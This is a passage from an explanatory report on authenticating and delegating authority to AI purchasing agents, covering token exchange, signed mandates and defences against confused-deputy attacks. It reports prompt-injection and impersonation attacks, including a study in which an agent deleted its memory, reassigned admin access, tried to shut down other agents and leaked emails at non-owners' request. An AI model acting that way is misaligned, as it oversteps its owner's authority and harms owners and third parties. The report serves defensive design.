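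Suppose Ana tells the purchasing agent on Monday to buy 400 seals as soon as the price falls below $15 each, and the price does so at 3 a.m. on Thursday. She has arguably consented to the payment. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, notes that UK law lets a payer consent in advance without approving each transaction.

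Authentication is harder to do in advance. Ana's fingerprint on Monday shows only that she was present that day. For online payments, the EU's technical rules also tie the authentication to a specific amount and payee, which she may not have known on Monday. The agent could use her stored PIN and a key to produce two authentication elements on Thursday, but these would not show whether she was present.

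Her company has several ways to handle the payment:

| Arrangement | When a person authenticates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approves the payment on her phone | Thursday | She may be asleep, or approve without reading |
| A token records that she authenticated earlier, with limits on time and use | Monday | Regulators may not accept it for a later payment |
| The agent spends from a wallet with a fixed balance | When someone loads the wallet | An attacker could spend the whole balance |
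| The company uses an exempt corporate payment process | Possibly never | The process has to qualify for the exemption |

Freshfields presents limited tokens as a practical solution but says firms may need guidance from regulators. *Agentic Payments* (2026), by another law firm, Osborne Clarke, explains that the EU has no special regime for agents, so the existing directive and technical rules apply. Osborne Clarke expects disputes over whether the user authorized the particular payee, amount and timing. Its recommendations include spending limits, lists of approved payees and a "step-up" check that brings the person back for certain payments.

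If an agent pays a fraudster, it is unclear who bears the loss. RUSI gives the example of a very small UK business whose agent settles invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use different bank details, and the agent pays. The business could claim that the payment was unauthorized, but its bank could reply that the business had authorized the agent to pay invoices.

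The business might instead use the UK scheme that reimburses victims tricked into sending money, but that scheme defines a scam as a fraudster manipulating, deceiving or persuading a consumer, and here the fraudster manipulated software. The business could argue much more convincingly that it never consented to this payment if it had allowed the software to pay only existing suppliers, using verified bank details.

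The EU's new Payment Services Regulation keeps the requirement for two elements. Berryman notes that it still has to be signed and published after Parliament's vote. If it enters into force early in 2027, most of its rules would apply from about late 2028.

The UK is considering bigger changes. Payment Expert (2026) reported that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment companies, announced in March 2026 that it would consider whether agent payments require new rules. HM Treasury then opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) on July 14. According to Buckingham Capital Consulting, the consultation closed on October 6 and included questions about authentication and liability when agents pay. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the government has already confirmed it will revoke the strong customer authentication requirements in the current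 regulations, so that the FCA can write rules focused more on outcomes.

In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA published its expectations for firms in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's summary, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms should work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities that could create. Two banks could reasonably reach different answers, so the agent Ana's company uses might be able to pay from one account but not from another.

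### Cloned faces and voices

All of these arrangements depend on the real Ana approving something, and software can now imitate a person's face and voice. RUSI cites the UK's fraud reporting agency, which recorded a 370 percent increase in 2025–26 in reports that AI had enabled a fraud. That figure covers every kind of AI-assisted fraud and depends on someone recognizing that AI was involved, so it doesn't show how often a cloned face or voice fooled a biometric check.

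NIST's rules already treat faces and voices with suspicion. Temoshok and colleagues prohibit voice comparison altogether. They require face recognition systems to look for presentation attacks, such as a photograph or mask held up to the camera, and recommend tests showing that fewer than 7 percent of such attacks succeed. A system that meets this standard may allow ten failed attempts in a row before it imposes a delay. At 7 percent per attempt, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries would be

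1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

or 52 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because a mask that fails once will often fail again.

NIST accepts a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as Ana's phone. If the phone itself does the face comparison, an attacker who has built a copy of her face from videos also needs the phone. The danger is greater when a central server does the comparison, because an attacker may be able to send it a synthetic video in place of the camera's signal. NIST therefore prefers comparison on the user's device and recommends that verifiers check which sensor took the measurement.

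Cloning is most useful against procedures that rely on a face or voice alone. If the help desk would restore Ana's access after a video call when she loses her phone, an attacker who can imitate her convincingly could make the same call and register a new phone. The attacker would then have a passkey to her account without having to break hers.

### Proof of personhood

Some websites need to check only that a visitor is a person who hasn't registered before, not who the visitor is. Under proposals for proof of personhood, an issuer would check that someone is a real person and give them one credential. The issuer could rely on government documents, a meeting in person or a biometric. World, the best-known project, scans people's irises with a purpose-built device.

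An anonymous credential gives its holder a different pseudonym on each website, so websites can't combine their records about her. Her pseudonym on any one site stays the same, so the site can detect an attempt to register twice. A site like Moltbook could then limit each person to ten agents. With that limit, its roughly 17,000 owners could have registered at most 170,000 agents instead of 1.5 million.

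One objection is that the credential shows that a person enrolled, not that a person is present. Ana could give hers to her assistant, and someone who needs money could sell theirs. A website could require a fresh biometric check at every visit, but this would give up some of the privacy the scheme is meant to provide, and people could still take payment to complete each check for someone else.

The issuer also becomes powerful. It could dishonestly invent people, or mistakenly turn away those who have no documents or can't complete a scan. People also can't replace their irises if their iris data leaks. Temoshok and colleagues mention techniques that make biometric records revocable, but note that few such systems are available.

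Proof of personhood is also of little use for Ana's order. The supplier needs to know that someone with authority to spend the company's money approved it, and a stranger's proof of personhood would be just as valid as hers.

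## Delegation: tying an agent's actions to a person

An agent can use a person's authority through impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the agent acts under the person's identity, so a verifier can't tell the two apart. In delegation, the person grants the agent limited authority, and the agent keeps its own identity.

The difference shows up in the records. Suppose the order for 400 shaft seals goes through the company's ordering system, which adds an entry to its access log:

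| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2:02 p.m. | 2:02 p.m. |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Actor | (blank) | purchasing/orchestrator |
| Action | Order 400 shaft seals | Order 400 shaft seals |

If the order was a mistake, the company can't tell from the impersonation entry whether Ana, her agent or someone who stole her session placed it. With the delegation entry, the company can examine that agent's logs and suspend it without locking Ana out. It can also set stricter rules for agents than for people, such as forbidding agents to add suppliers. According to South, services today often log an agent's call exactly as they log the user's own.

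The delegation entry is only as reliable as the agent's login, because anyone who steals the orchestrating agent's key will appear in the log as that agent.

### Token exchange, field by field

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an IETF standard, lets a program trade the tokens it has for a new one. To get a token that names both Ana and itself, the orchestrating agent's software sends the company's authorization server this request:

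| Field | In Ana's case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Token exchange | States the kind of request |
| `subject_token` | The token from Ana's login | Shows whose authority the agent wants to use |
| `subject_token_type` | Access token | Tells the server how to read it |
| `actor_token` | The agent's own credential, perhaps from SPIFFE | Shows who will be acting |
| `actor_token_type` | JWT, a common signed format | Tells the server how to read it |
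| `audience` | The ordering system | Limits where the new token works |
| `scope` | `orders:create` | Limits what it permits |

The server checks both tokens and the company's policy on which agents may act for Ana. If all is well, it signs a new token with these contents:

| Claim | Value |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The company's authorization server |
| `sub` (subject) | Ana |
| `act` (actor) | purchasing/orchestrator |
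| `aud` (audience) | The ordering system |
| `scope` | `orders:create` |
| `exp` (expiry) | Ten minutes from now |

The actor token is optional. If the agent leaves it out, the server may issue a token that names only Ana, and the log entry will again omit the actor. A company can therefore use token exchange and still have agents that impersonate their users.

When the orchestrating agent starts a sub-agent, the software repeats the exchange. The orchestrating agent's token is now the subject token, and the sub-agent's credential is the actor token. The new token can keep the earlier actor inside the current one:

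```
"sub": "ana",
"act": {
  "sub": "purchasing/sub-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing/orchestrator" }
}
```

Under the standard, a service decides on access based on Ana and the current actor, the sub-agent. The nested claim records earlier actors, but they don't affect the decision. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, a proposal for an Agent Identity Protocol, therefore overstates the problem in objecting that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. But nesting is optional, and the authorization server writes the whole history itself. The orchestrating agent never signs a statement that it handed over the job, so anyone who reads the token has to trust the server about every link.

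### From $5,000 to one purchase

Each hop should also reduce what the next agent may do. Suppose Ana gives the orchestrating agent permission to order parts up to $5,000 this week, and the agents divide up the work:

| Holder | May order | Limit | Expires | Further hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating agent | Parts from approved suppliers | $5,000 | Friday, 5 p.m. | 2 |
| Gasket buyer | Gaskets from two named suppliers | $1,500 | Today, 5 p.m. | 1 |
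| Ordering sub-agent | 120 gaskets, part G-40, from one supplier | $1,200 | In ten minutes | 0 |

The ordering sub-agent buys 120 gaskets at $9.50 each, for $1,140. Every entry fits within the one above it, so the purchase falls within what Ana allowed.

Software can easily check that 1,200 ≤ 1,500 ≤ 5,000, and compare the times and hop counts in the same way. To check that gaskets are parts, it needs a list of what counts as a part. Ana's company may have one, but a supplier might file gaskets under "consumables" and reject a valid order. OAuth offers little help, since a scope is a string whose meaning each authorization server defines.

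Some proposals use a language model to turn a person's instructions into limits on what an agent may do. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that picks scopes by how closely their meaning matches the task. South suggests that AI could translate plain instructions into formal rules for ordinary software to enforce. The model would then play no part in enforcement, but if it mistranslated an instruction, the software would still enforce the resulting rule.

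In Prakash's protocol, a budget limits only a single token, so the software running the agents has to keep track of total spending. If the orchestrating agent starts four buyers with $1,500 each, every token is within the $5,000 limit, but together they permit $6,000.

A central budget server could set aside $1,500 whenever a buyer starts. After three buyers, only $500 would be left, and the fourth would get nothing. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead sets money aside just before each transaction. If each of the four buyers wants to spend $1,140, the total is $4,560 and every purchase can go ahead. Each reservation is a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both claim the last $1,000. With either method, the agents have to contact a shared counter before they buy anything.

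### Canceling every branch

If Ana withdraws her permission at noon, an authorization server that knows this can refuse new exchanges immediately, but tokens it has already issued may work until they expire. If the server instead checks only whether the old token is still valid, and gives each new one a full ten minutes, a chain with two further exchanges could last until almost 12:30. If no token may outlive the one it came from, every token in the chain expires by 12:10.

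Tokens that agents can pass on without contacting a server are harder to cancel, because nobody has a list of them. South calls revocation in such systems a critical and largely unsolved problem. One partial solution is the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol that services can use to notify one another that someone's access should end. Another is to restrict a token to a set number of uses, such as one order, which limits the damage if a service learns late that the token was cancelled.

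Branches can also share an agent. If the gasket buyer works for both Ana and a colleague, withdrawing Ana's permission should end her purchases but not the colleague's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that treats delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent path to it remains valid. The services still have to check which path each request came through, or the buyer could continue Ana's purchases under the colleague's permission.

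Canceling a token doesn't cancel an order that an agent has already placed, and a sub-agent may retry a request that was never answered. When Ana's company retires an agent for good, it also has to remove the agent's registration everywhere. South warns that if the company only revokes the current credentials, the agent may stay registered and other systems may still trust it.

### Tokens that a holder can restrict but not widen

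With token exchange, only the authorization server can narrow a permission, so every hop requires a request to it. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder do it instead. They rely on a function called HMAC, which combines a key with some text to produce a short value from which nobody can recover the key. If the ordering system has a secret key *K*, the chain looks like this:

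s₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 1,500")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "part = G-40")

The orchestrating agent receives the identifier and s₀. It adds the spending limit, computes s₁ and gives the gasket buyer everything except s₀. The buyer can add the part number and compute s₂, but it can't remove the spending limit without s₀. The ordering system has *K*, so it can recompute the chain and check that the result matches.

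Any service that checks a macaroon this way needs *K*, and anyone with *K* can create new macaroons. Prakash therefore considers every verifier a potential forger. Sharing *K* is acceptable inside Ana's company, but the company wouldn't want to give it to a supplier.

Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of rules together with a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. The holder uses that key to sign the next block, which contains another new public key, and so on. The supplier can check the chain with the issuer's public key but can't create a chain itself. The rules are written in Datalog, a small logic language. A request must satisfy the checks in every block, so an extra check can only restrict the token.

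Macaroons and Biscuits both let an agent delegate while the authorization server is unreachable. However, a thief who copies an ordinary macaroon or Biscuit can use it and pass on restricted versions. Tying the token to a key, as DPoP does, would stop a thief who has the token but not the key.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash published AIP in March 2026 as a way to carry Biscuit chains through MCP, ordinary web requests and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents. Long-lived agents have names based on a web domain, while short-lived sub-agents use their public keys as names. Each hop adds a block that names both agents, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the delegation. When the work is done, the last agent can add a block with a hash of the result and the cost.

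The protocol rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, which repeated six attacks 100 times each. The six included an expired token, a forged token and an attempt to use a tool outside the permitted scope. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of them. They missed an agent that delegated too many times and one that gave no reason for delegating, but ordinary tokens have no rules against either. The requirement for a reason is also easy to satisfy, because any non-empty text passes.

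Signing every hop takes little time compared with running a model. In ten runs with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and checking the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, less than a tenth of a percent. Each hop added 340 to 380 bytes, so a chain of five fit in less than 2.5 kilobytes. Everything ran on one machine, so the timings leave out fetching keys over the internet.

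The first version has no working system for revocation and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. Unless someone else also signs the final block, it is only the agent's own account of its work. An agent that spent $1,140 could report $940, and the signature would prove only which agent made the report.

### Delegation between companies

South concludes that current standards work well when one organization controls the agents, the services and the logins, but leave serious gaps when an agent deals with another organization. For example, Ana's supplier has no reason to accept a token from her company's authorization server unless the two companies have agreed to this beforehand.

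In January 2025, South and others proposed authenticated delegation, which builds on OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard. It uses three tokens. The first, issued by Ana's login provider, identifies her, and the second describes the agent. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do for her. A supplier that received all three could check who had delegated what to which agent, but it would still have to trust the tokens' issuers, understand the stated limits and enforce them. Zhou and Zhang likewise point out that the records in such schemes support a decision that each service has to carry out.

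Older services that expect a plain API key are another weak point. South suggests a gateway that accepts a detailed agent token and exchanges it for that key. This lets the agent use the service, but the service's log will contain only the key, so an investigator would also need the gateway's log to find out which agent placed an order.

### What an agent card proves

Before the sub-agent sends an order, it has to decide whether it has found the right supplier. In A2A, an agent publishes a description of itself called an agent card, usually at a standard location on its web domain. Prakash notes that the identities in these cards are self-declared.

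| On the supplier's card | What the sub-agent can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Name and company | Someone with control of the domain published the card | That the domain belongs to the company |
| Address for requests | The server has a valid certificate for that address | That the server runs the agent on the card |
| Skills, such as quoting prices | Nothing in advance | That the agent can do this, and does it honestly |
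| Signature, if there is one | The holder of a particular key signed this exact card | That the key belongs to the supplier |

An impostor could register a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter, get a certificate for it and publish a correctly signed card. The sub-agent can detect the impostor by checking the card against the supplier's real domain or public key, if Ana's company recorded either when it opened its account. It then relies on that record to identify the supplier and uses the card to find out how to communicate with it.

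### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies delegation to purchases through signed records called mandates. As South describes it, the user gives an instruction, which becomes a signed Intent Mandate. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the user approves the purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If the user has authorized the purchase in advance, the agent may create the Cart Mandate itself, provided the offer meets the conditions exactly.

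Suppose Ana signs an intent to buy 400 seals of a particular type for less than $15 each. At 3 a.m. the agent finds them at $14.20 and signs for $5,680. If Ana later denies having ordered them, the supplier can produce both mandates, which are much better evidence than a log entry with only her name.

The protection depends on how Ana states her conditions. Software can check a part number, a quantity and a price. But if the intent is to buy "good-quality seals at a fair price", a model has to judge whether an offer qualifies, and a dishonest product page can influence that judgment. Even when Ana signs the cart herself, her signature shows that she accepted this offer, but not that the agent showed her the best offers. And unless someone records that an intent has been used, an agent could present it to two suppliers and buy 800 seals.

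Blackburn and colleagues, executives at the identity company ChainIT, propose stricter controls for payments. Their system computes a hash over the payer, payee, destination account, amount, fees and other details, and ties each approval to that hash. If anyone changes the account number after Ana approves, the hash no longer matches. A separate single-use credential then permits the payment. The model can propose payments but never has access to the account's credentials. Payments within the agent's limits go ahead automatically, but Ana must approve a new payee or a higher amount.

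### The confused deputy

The strongest objection to relying on valid identity and permissions is that an agent can have both and still do what an attacker wants. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates other programs, which had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory that also contained the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

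Suppose the ordering sub-agent reads a supplier's product page where someone has hidden a note that all customers must order the premium version of part G-40. The sub-agent buys 100 premium gaskets at $11.90, for $1,190. If its token only restricts it to buying gaskets from this supplier for up to $1,200, the purchase is within its limits and all the signatures are valid. The log correctly records Ana and the sub-agent. Prakash explicitly states that AIP cannot prevent misuse within the granted scope.

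Narrow permissions can at least limit the loss. If the token only allows the purchase of 120 standard gaskets, the attack fails, and if it caps spending at $1,200, the attack can't cost $5,000. But Ana's company has to choose these limits before it's clear exactly what the agent needs. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents often find the right resource or tool only partway through a job. A reasonable compromise is to give the sub-agent broad read access, restrict what it can buy, and require approval to expand its permissions.

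Hardy's remedy was to have each request carry the permission it needs. A user who wanted the compiler to write to a file would have to hand over permission for that file, and this user had none for the billing records. The same idea helps a purchasing agent that serves several people. If it uses Ana's token only for Ana's requests, a colleague can't get it to spend her budget. It doesn't help with the product page, because there the sub-agent is already working for Ana with her permission, and the page changes how it uses that permission.

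Other defenses therefore check the action itself. Zhou and Zhang describe tools that examine each call before it runs, including ToolFence, which also checks where sensitive values came from. The company could require that a supplier's bank account number come from its own directory. An order with an account number from an email would then fail, however convincing the email was.

Information-flow control extends this to everything the agent reads. The software around the agent labels each piece of data with its source and tracks how the agent uses it. Zhou and Zhang separate information that may influence a decision from information that may authorize one. The agent can take a price from a supplier's quote and an address from the company directory, but neither source can authorize it to buy something else or send documents to a new recipient.

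These checks can stop a wrong account number or an unapproved supplier. They are much less useful when the job requires judgment about a stranger's text, such as deciding which gasket is the better buy. The product page should influence that choice, and a rule that made the agent ignore it would leave the agent unable to shop. The checks also depend on correct rules and labels. When a bad action gets through, the company can at least use delegation records to find out which agent to stop and whose permission it was using.

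### Does the supplier need to know which agent?

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), the identity consultant Heather Flanagan asks why services want to identify agents. The reasons include settling liability, blocking malicious traffic, giving agents a more suitable interface and protecting business models that depend on people seeing advertisements. These purposes require different information, and some don't require the agent's identity. A service can also establish that an agent has authority without knowing which person granted it.

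For Ana's order, each party could make do with quite little:

| Question | Who needs the answer | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who will pay? | The supplier | Proof that the order binds Ana's company |
| Which agent made a mistake? | Ana's company | The names of the agent and the running instance |
| Did an authorized person consent? | The company, and perhaps its bank | Ana's approval |
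| Is this visitor flooding the site? | The supplier | A limit on requests per token or operator |

The company could therefore send the supplier a token containing only the company's name and an order number, and keep the names of Ana and the sub-agent in its own records to look up if there were a dispute. But the supplier would then need the company's cooperation to find out what had happened, so it might reasonably insist on more detail from a customer it didn't know.

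The privacy risk is greater for private individuals. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions reveal the purpose, the constraints and how much the person was willing to delegate, whereas a browsing history might show only visits to several airlines' websites. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, services could combine what they knew about that person.

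Some of the features that make delegation easy to audit also weaken privacy. AIP requires a reason for each delegation, and the delegation chain travels with the request. In Prakash's example, the search service receives "research query: climate policy trends" along with the names of the agents involved. If the query were a medical question, every service that checks the token would receive it too. To reveal less, an agent could use a different identifier for each service and give its reasons only in a record that the agent's owner keeps.

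South suggests anonymous credentials as one way to limit what services learn, but fitting them into existing standards and regulations remains difficult. Anonymous credentials also can't hide what the agent has to disclose to do its job. For example, if a passenger needs a particular seat because of a medical condition, the airline has to learn about the condition.

### Standards work in late 2026

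In a blog post on agent identity, NIST warned against reverting to outdated security practices and recommended building on existing identity standards. The post drew on public comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. On October 27, NIST followed it with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agent identity, authentication and authorization, which is about designing the systems that manage agents' identities.

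Booth and colleagues' concept paper proposes a project that leaves out other companies' agents for now. Later phases may include them, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP.

The IETF is also building on existing protocols. Prakash reviewed several drafts from early 2026. One ties an agent's identity to its owner's but doesn't handle chains of more than two parties. Another, Transaction Tokens for Agents, passes the names of the agent and its principal from service to service. It works within one organization's systems and doesn't narrow permissions along the way, so it would solve the logging problem for Ana's company but not the supplier's problem of whom to trust.

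At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on what an OAuth client identifier refers to. Flanagan reports that the standards community has not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. The distinction matters when an agent starts a sub-agent, because the service may need to identify which of the two is calling.

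IETF participants discussed Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) in a separate "birds of a feather" session, a format for exploring a topic before deciding whether to form a working group. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use these mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as developing them.

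## How an agent checks who is instructing it

At most steps in Ana's order, an agent has to prove its identity to someone else, but at two steps it has to check who is instructing it. The orchestrating agent has to check that the order for 400 seals comes from Ana, and the sub-agent has to check that its task comes from the orchestrating agent. If either agent wrongly accepts a message, whoever wrote it can use all of that agent's credentials through the agent.

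A model is poorly equipped to check who is instructing it because it reads text. Ana's colleagues can recognize her face and voice (though software can now clone both), and a server can verify a signature. But "This is Ana, please double the order" contains the same characters whether Ana or a stranger typed it. Evidence for a name, title or claim of authority in a message therefore has to come from outside the message.

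### The channel and the message

The software around the model can supply some of the evidence about who is instructing it. In the format that OpenAI's models use, every message has a role that gives its source as OpenAI, the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. The application, not the model, sets this role, according to the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). If the software puts a web page in a tool message, text on the page can't gain the user's authority by claiming to come from the user.

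But several people can send messages under the same role. Developers can also send any sequence of messages, including replies that the model never wrote. In applications built on OpenAI's API, the model can't determine whether there is a user separate from the developer. If the purchasing agent's software puts everything from the company chat in the user role, then a new intern, or a supplier who has joined the chat, has the same authority as Ana.

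Ana's company therefore needs two separate checks. Software can authenticate the channel by testing whether a message came from an account or key registered to Ana, and the model can assess whether the request makes sense for this job. The software check doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is. The model can catch an odd request that has a valid signature, but a persuasive enough message may still lead it to accept the request.

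### Agents that accepted a false owner

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks with six agents and were encouraged to break things. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner and its own virtual machine and memory files, and could run commands and edit its own instructions. The agents talked to owners and outsiders by email and on Discord, a chat platform.

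One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected the impersonation from the researcher's Discord user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes.

The researcher next opened a private channel under the false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier refusals, and it accepted the name and the tone of the messages as sufficient proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. It also changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

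Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, but point out that this works only on platforms that have such an ID. This approach also relies on the model to compare the sender's ID with the owner's. A few lines of ordinary code could compare them before the model reads anything, and would work the same way in new and old channels.

Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study was meant to show that such impersonation can work, and it did not estimate how often it does.

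Non-owners often got agents to comply without impersonating anyone. The two agents on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, carried out most of the file operations that a non-owner requested, even though these didn't benefit their owner. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that were unrelated to that person. Doug refused a request to set up a meeting with its owner, treating it as suspicious, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

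The agents did much better with messages that looked like attacks. In one test, a researcher sent an agent more than 14 variations of text formatted to look like system commands from an administrator, and the agent rejected them all, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Shapira and colleagues think it was responding to what the requests meant rather than to their format or claimed authority.

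That would also explain the agents' failures. If a model judges only the content of a request, it will refuse requests that look harmful and carry out those that look harmless, whoever sends them. But listing someone's emails is harmless only when the right person asks. Requests like this need authentication, and better judgment of their content would not replace it.

In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents disbelieved the email and messaged the owner's Discord account for confirmation. The reply, "I am still me, your creator", satisfied them, but an impostor in control of that account could have sent it. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account.

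The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug said that accepting them would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". This reasoning works well against an impostor, but it would also shut out an owner who had really lost the account. Ana's company has to choose in advance a second way to reach her agent, such as a key held by its security team, because nobody can convincingly set one up during a dispute.

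### Requests from other agents

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested how models respond to requests from another agent. Each model had access to a computer's terminal, and a peer agent asked it to run a harmful command. All of the models ran the command while still answering the task correctly, so their output showed no sign of a problem. The attack needed no prompt injection or other trick to get around the models' training.

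The paper kept the agent's structure the same as in its other attacks so that only the trust between agents would change. It concludes that models seem to apply different security policies to agents than to people. The result is strong evidence of a weakness in the models of mid-2025, but the cause of that weakness is less certain. An agent with a terminal exists to run commands for others, so it may have treated another agent's request as part of its task.

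An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) had models play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who may return some. Most of the models sent more to human players than to other agents. Telling a model not to trust the other player usually reduced its trust, but only a few models, such as GPT-4, followed both instructions to trust and instructions not to trust.

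The two results may be compatible, since the models were from different years and a model can expect little generosity from a partner and still follow that partner's instructions. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) cites a psychological definition of trust as confidence that another party will do what it says it will. Authentication establishes which party is speaking, so that a good or bad record can be linked to that party, but it doesn't provide this confidence. The same paper mentions research on deception games such as Werewolf, in which larger models were better at deceiving others but also easier to deceive. Ana's company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will spot someone posing as a colleague.

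### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the document suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best for all of them. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and look harder at requests to loosen its behavior than at requests to be more careful.

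Under the rules for agents, Claude should treat instructions inside an email or a search result as information, not commands. It should trust a channel less the more easily someone could tamper with it, and never assume that a channel is completely secure. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved. For example, if a sub-agent writes "Ana has approved $6,400", the orchestrating agent still has to check whether she did.

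OpenAI relies more on the position of a message. The October 2025 Model Spec ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user. Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked source delegates it. If it isn't clear where an instruction came from, the model should ask before doing anything that could have serious consequences.

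OpenAI last updated its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old spec and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk, and models may not use delegation to get around a restriction. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects to a level where users can override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change but relays an assessment that it makes little difference in practice.

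KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade press article, reports that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when a payee's bank details have changed. Preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Even if Ana has approved the last twenty orders over her limit, her agent can't conclude that she has approved the next one.

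These rules are sensible, and a model that followed them perfectly would have avoided most of Ash's mistakes, but it still couldn't verify anyone's identity from text. Models also don't follow the rules perfectly. OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always meet the constitution's ideals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its spec.

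### Signed and labeled instructions

Ana's company can do the verification in software and give the model the result. Her order might reach the orchestrating agent like this:

1. Ana logs in to the company's app and types the order. The app signs a record containing her account ID, the agent's name, a job number, the time, a unique message number and the full text.
2. The agent's software checks the signature against a key in the company's registry. It also checks that the message is recent, names this agent as recipient and has a number it hasn't seen before.
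3. The software looks up what Ana may authorize and writes a label with her verified identity. It takes nothing in the label from the text of the message.
4. The model reads the label and the message, and proposes an action as structured data, with separate fields for the supplier, item, quantity and price.
5. A separate program compares the action with Ana's limits. For a high-impact action, it also requires a fresh proof from her, such as an approval on her phone that covers exactly these fields.
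6. If the checks succeed, the credential broker sends the order.

In step 3, the software has to keep the label apart from the message, or an attacker could write a convincing label inside the message. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in a block marked as untrusted, or in a format such as JSON. JSON's rules for escaping special characters prevent text inside a field from closing the field early and passing as something else.

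Other messages need labels as well:

| Message | What the software can verify | Label for the model | What the message can authorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's order in the app | Her login and the app's signature | Ana, verified | Purchases within her limits |
| A chat message from "Ana" on an unknown account | An account ID that isn't hers | Unknown sender | Nothing |
| A quote forwarded by the sub-agent | The sub-agent's signature and the job number | Sub-agent, quoting an outside source | Nothing |
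| An email from the supplier | At best, the domain that sent it | Outside source | Nothing |
| A note in the agent's memory | The source of the note, if the software recorded it | The label of the original source | No more than the original message could |

The last row guards against another attack described in *Agents of Chaos*. A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The document was on another website, where the non-owner could still edit it. After the non-owner added new rules, Ash tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the server and sent unauthorized emails. If the software had labeled the document as an outside source each time Ash opened it, the document would have gained no authority from being linked in Ash's memory.

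The company also has to decide which actions are high-impact. Large payments, new payees, changed bank details and deletions are obvious choices. Sending information out should count too, since Ash did the most damage to other people's privacy by answering requests to read emails. But if Ana had to approve every email, she would soon stop reading the prompts. The program could let the agent write freely to people who are already part of a job and ask her only about new recipients.

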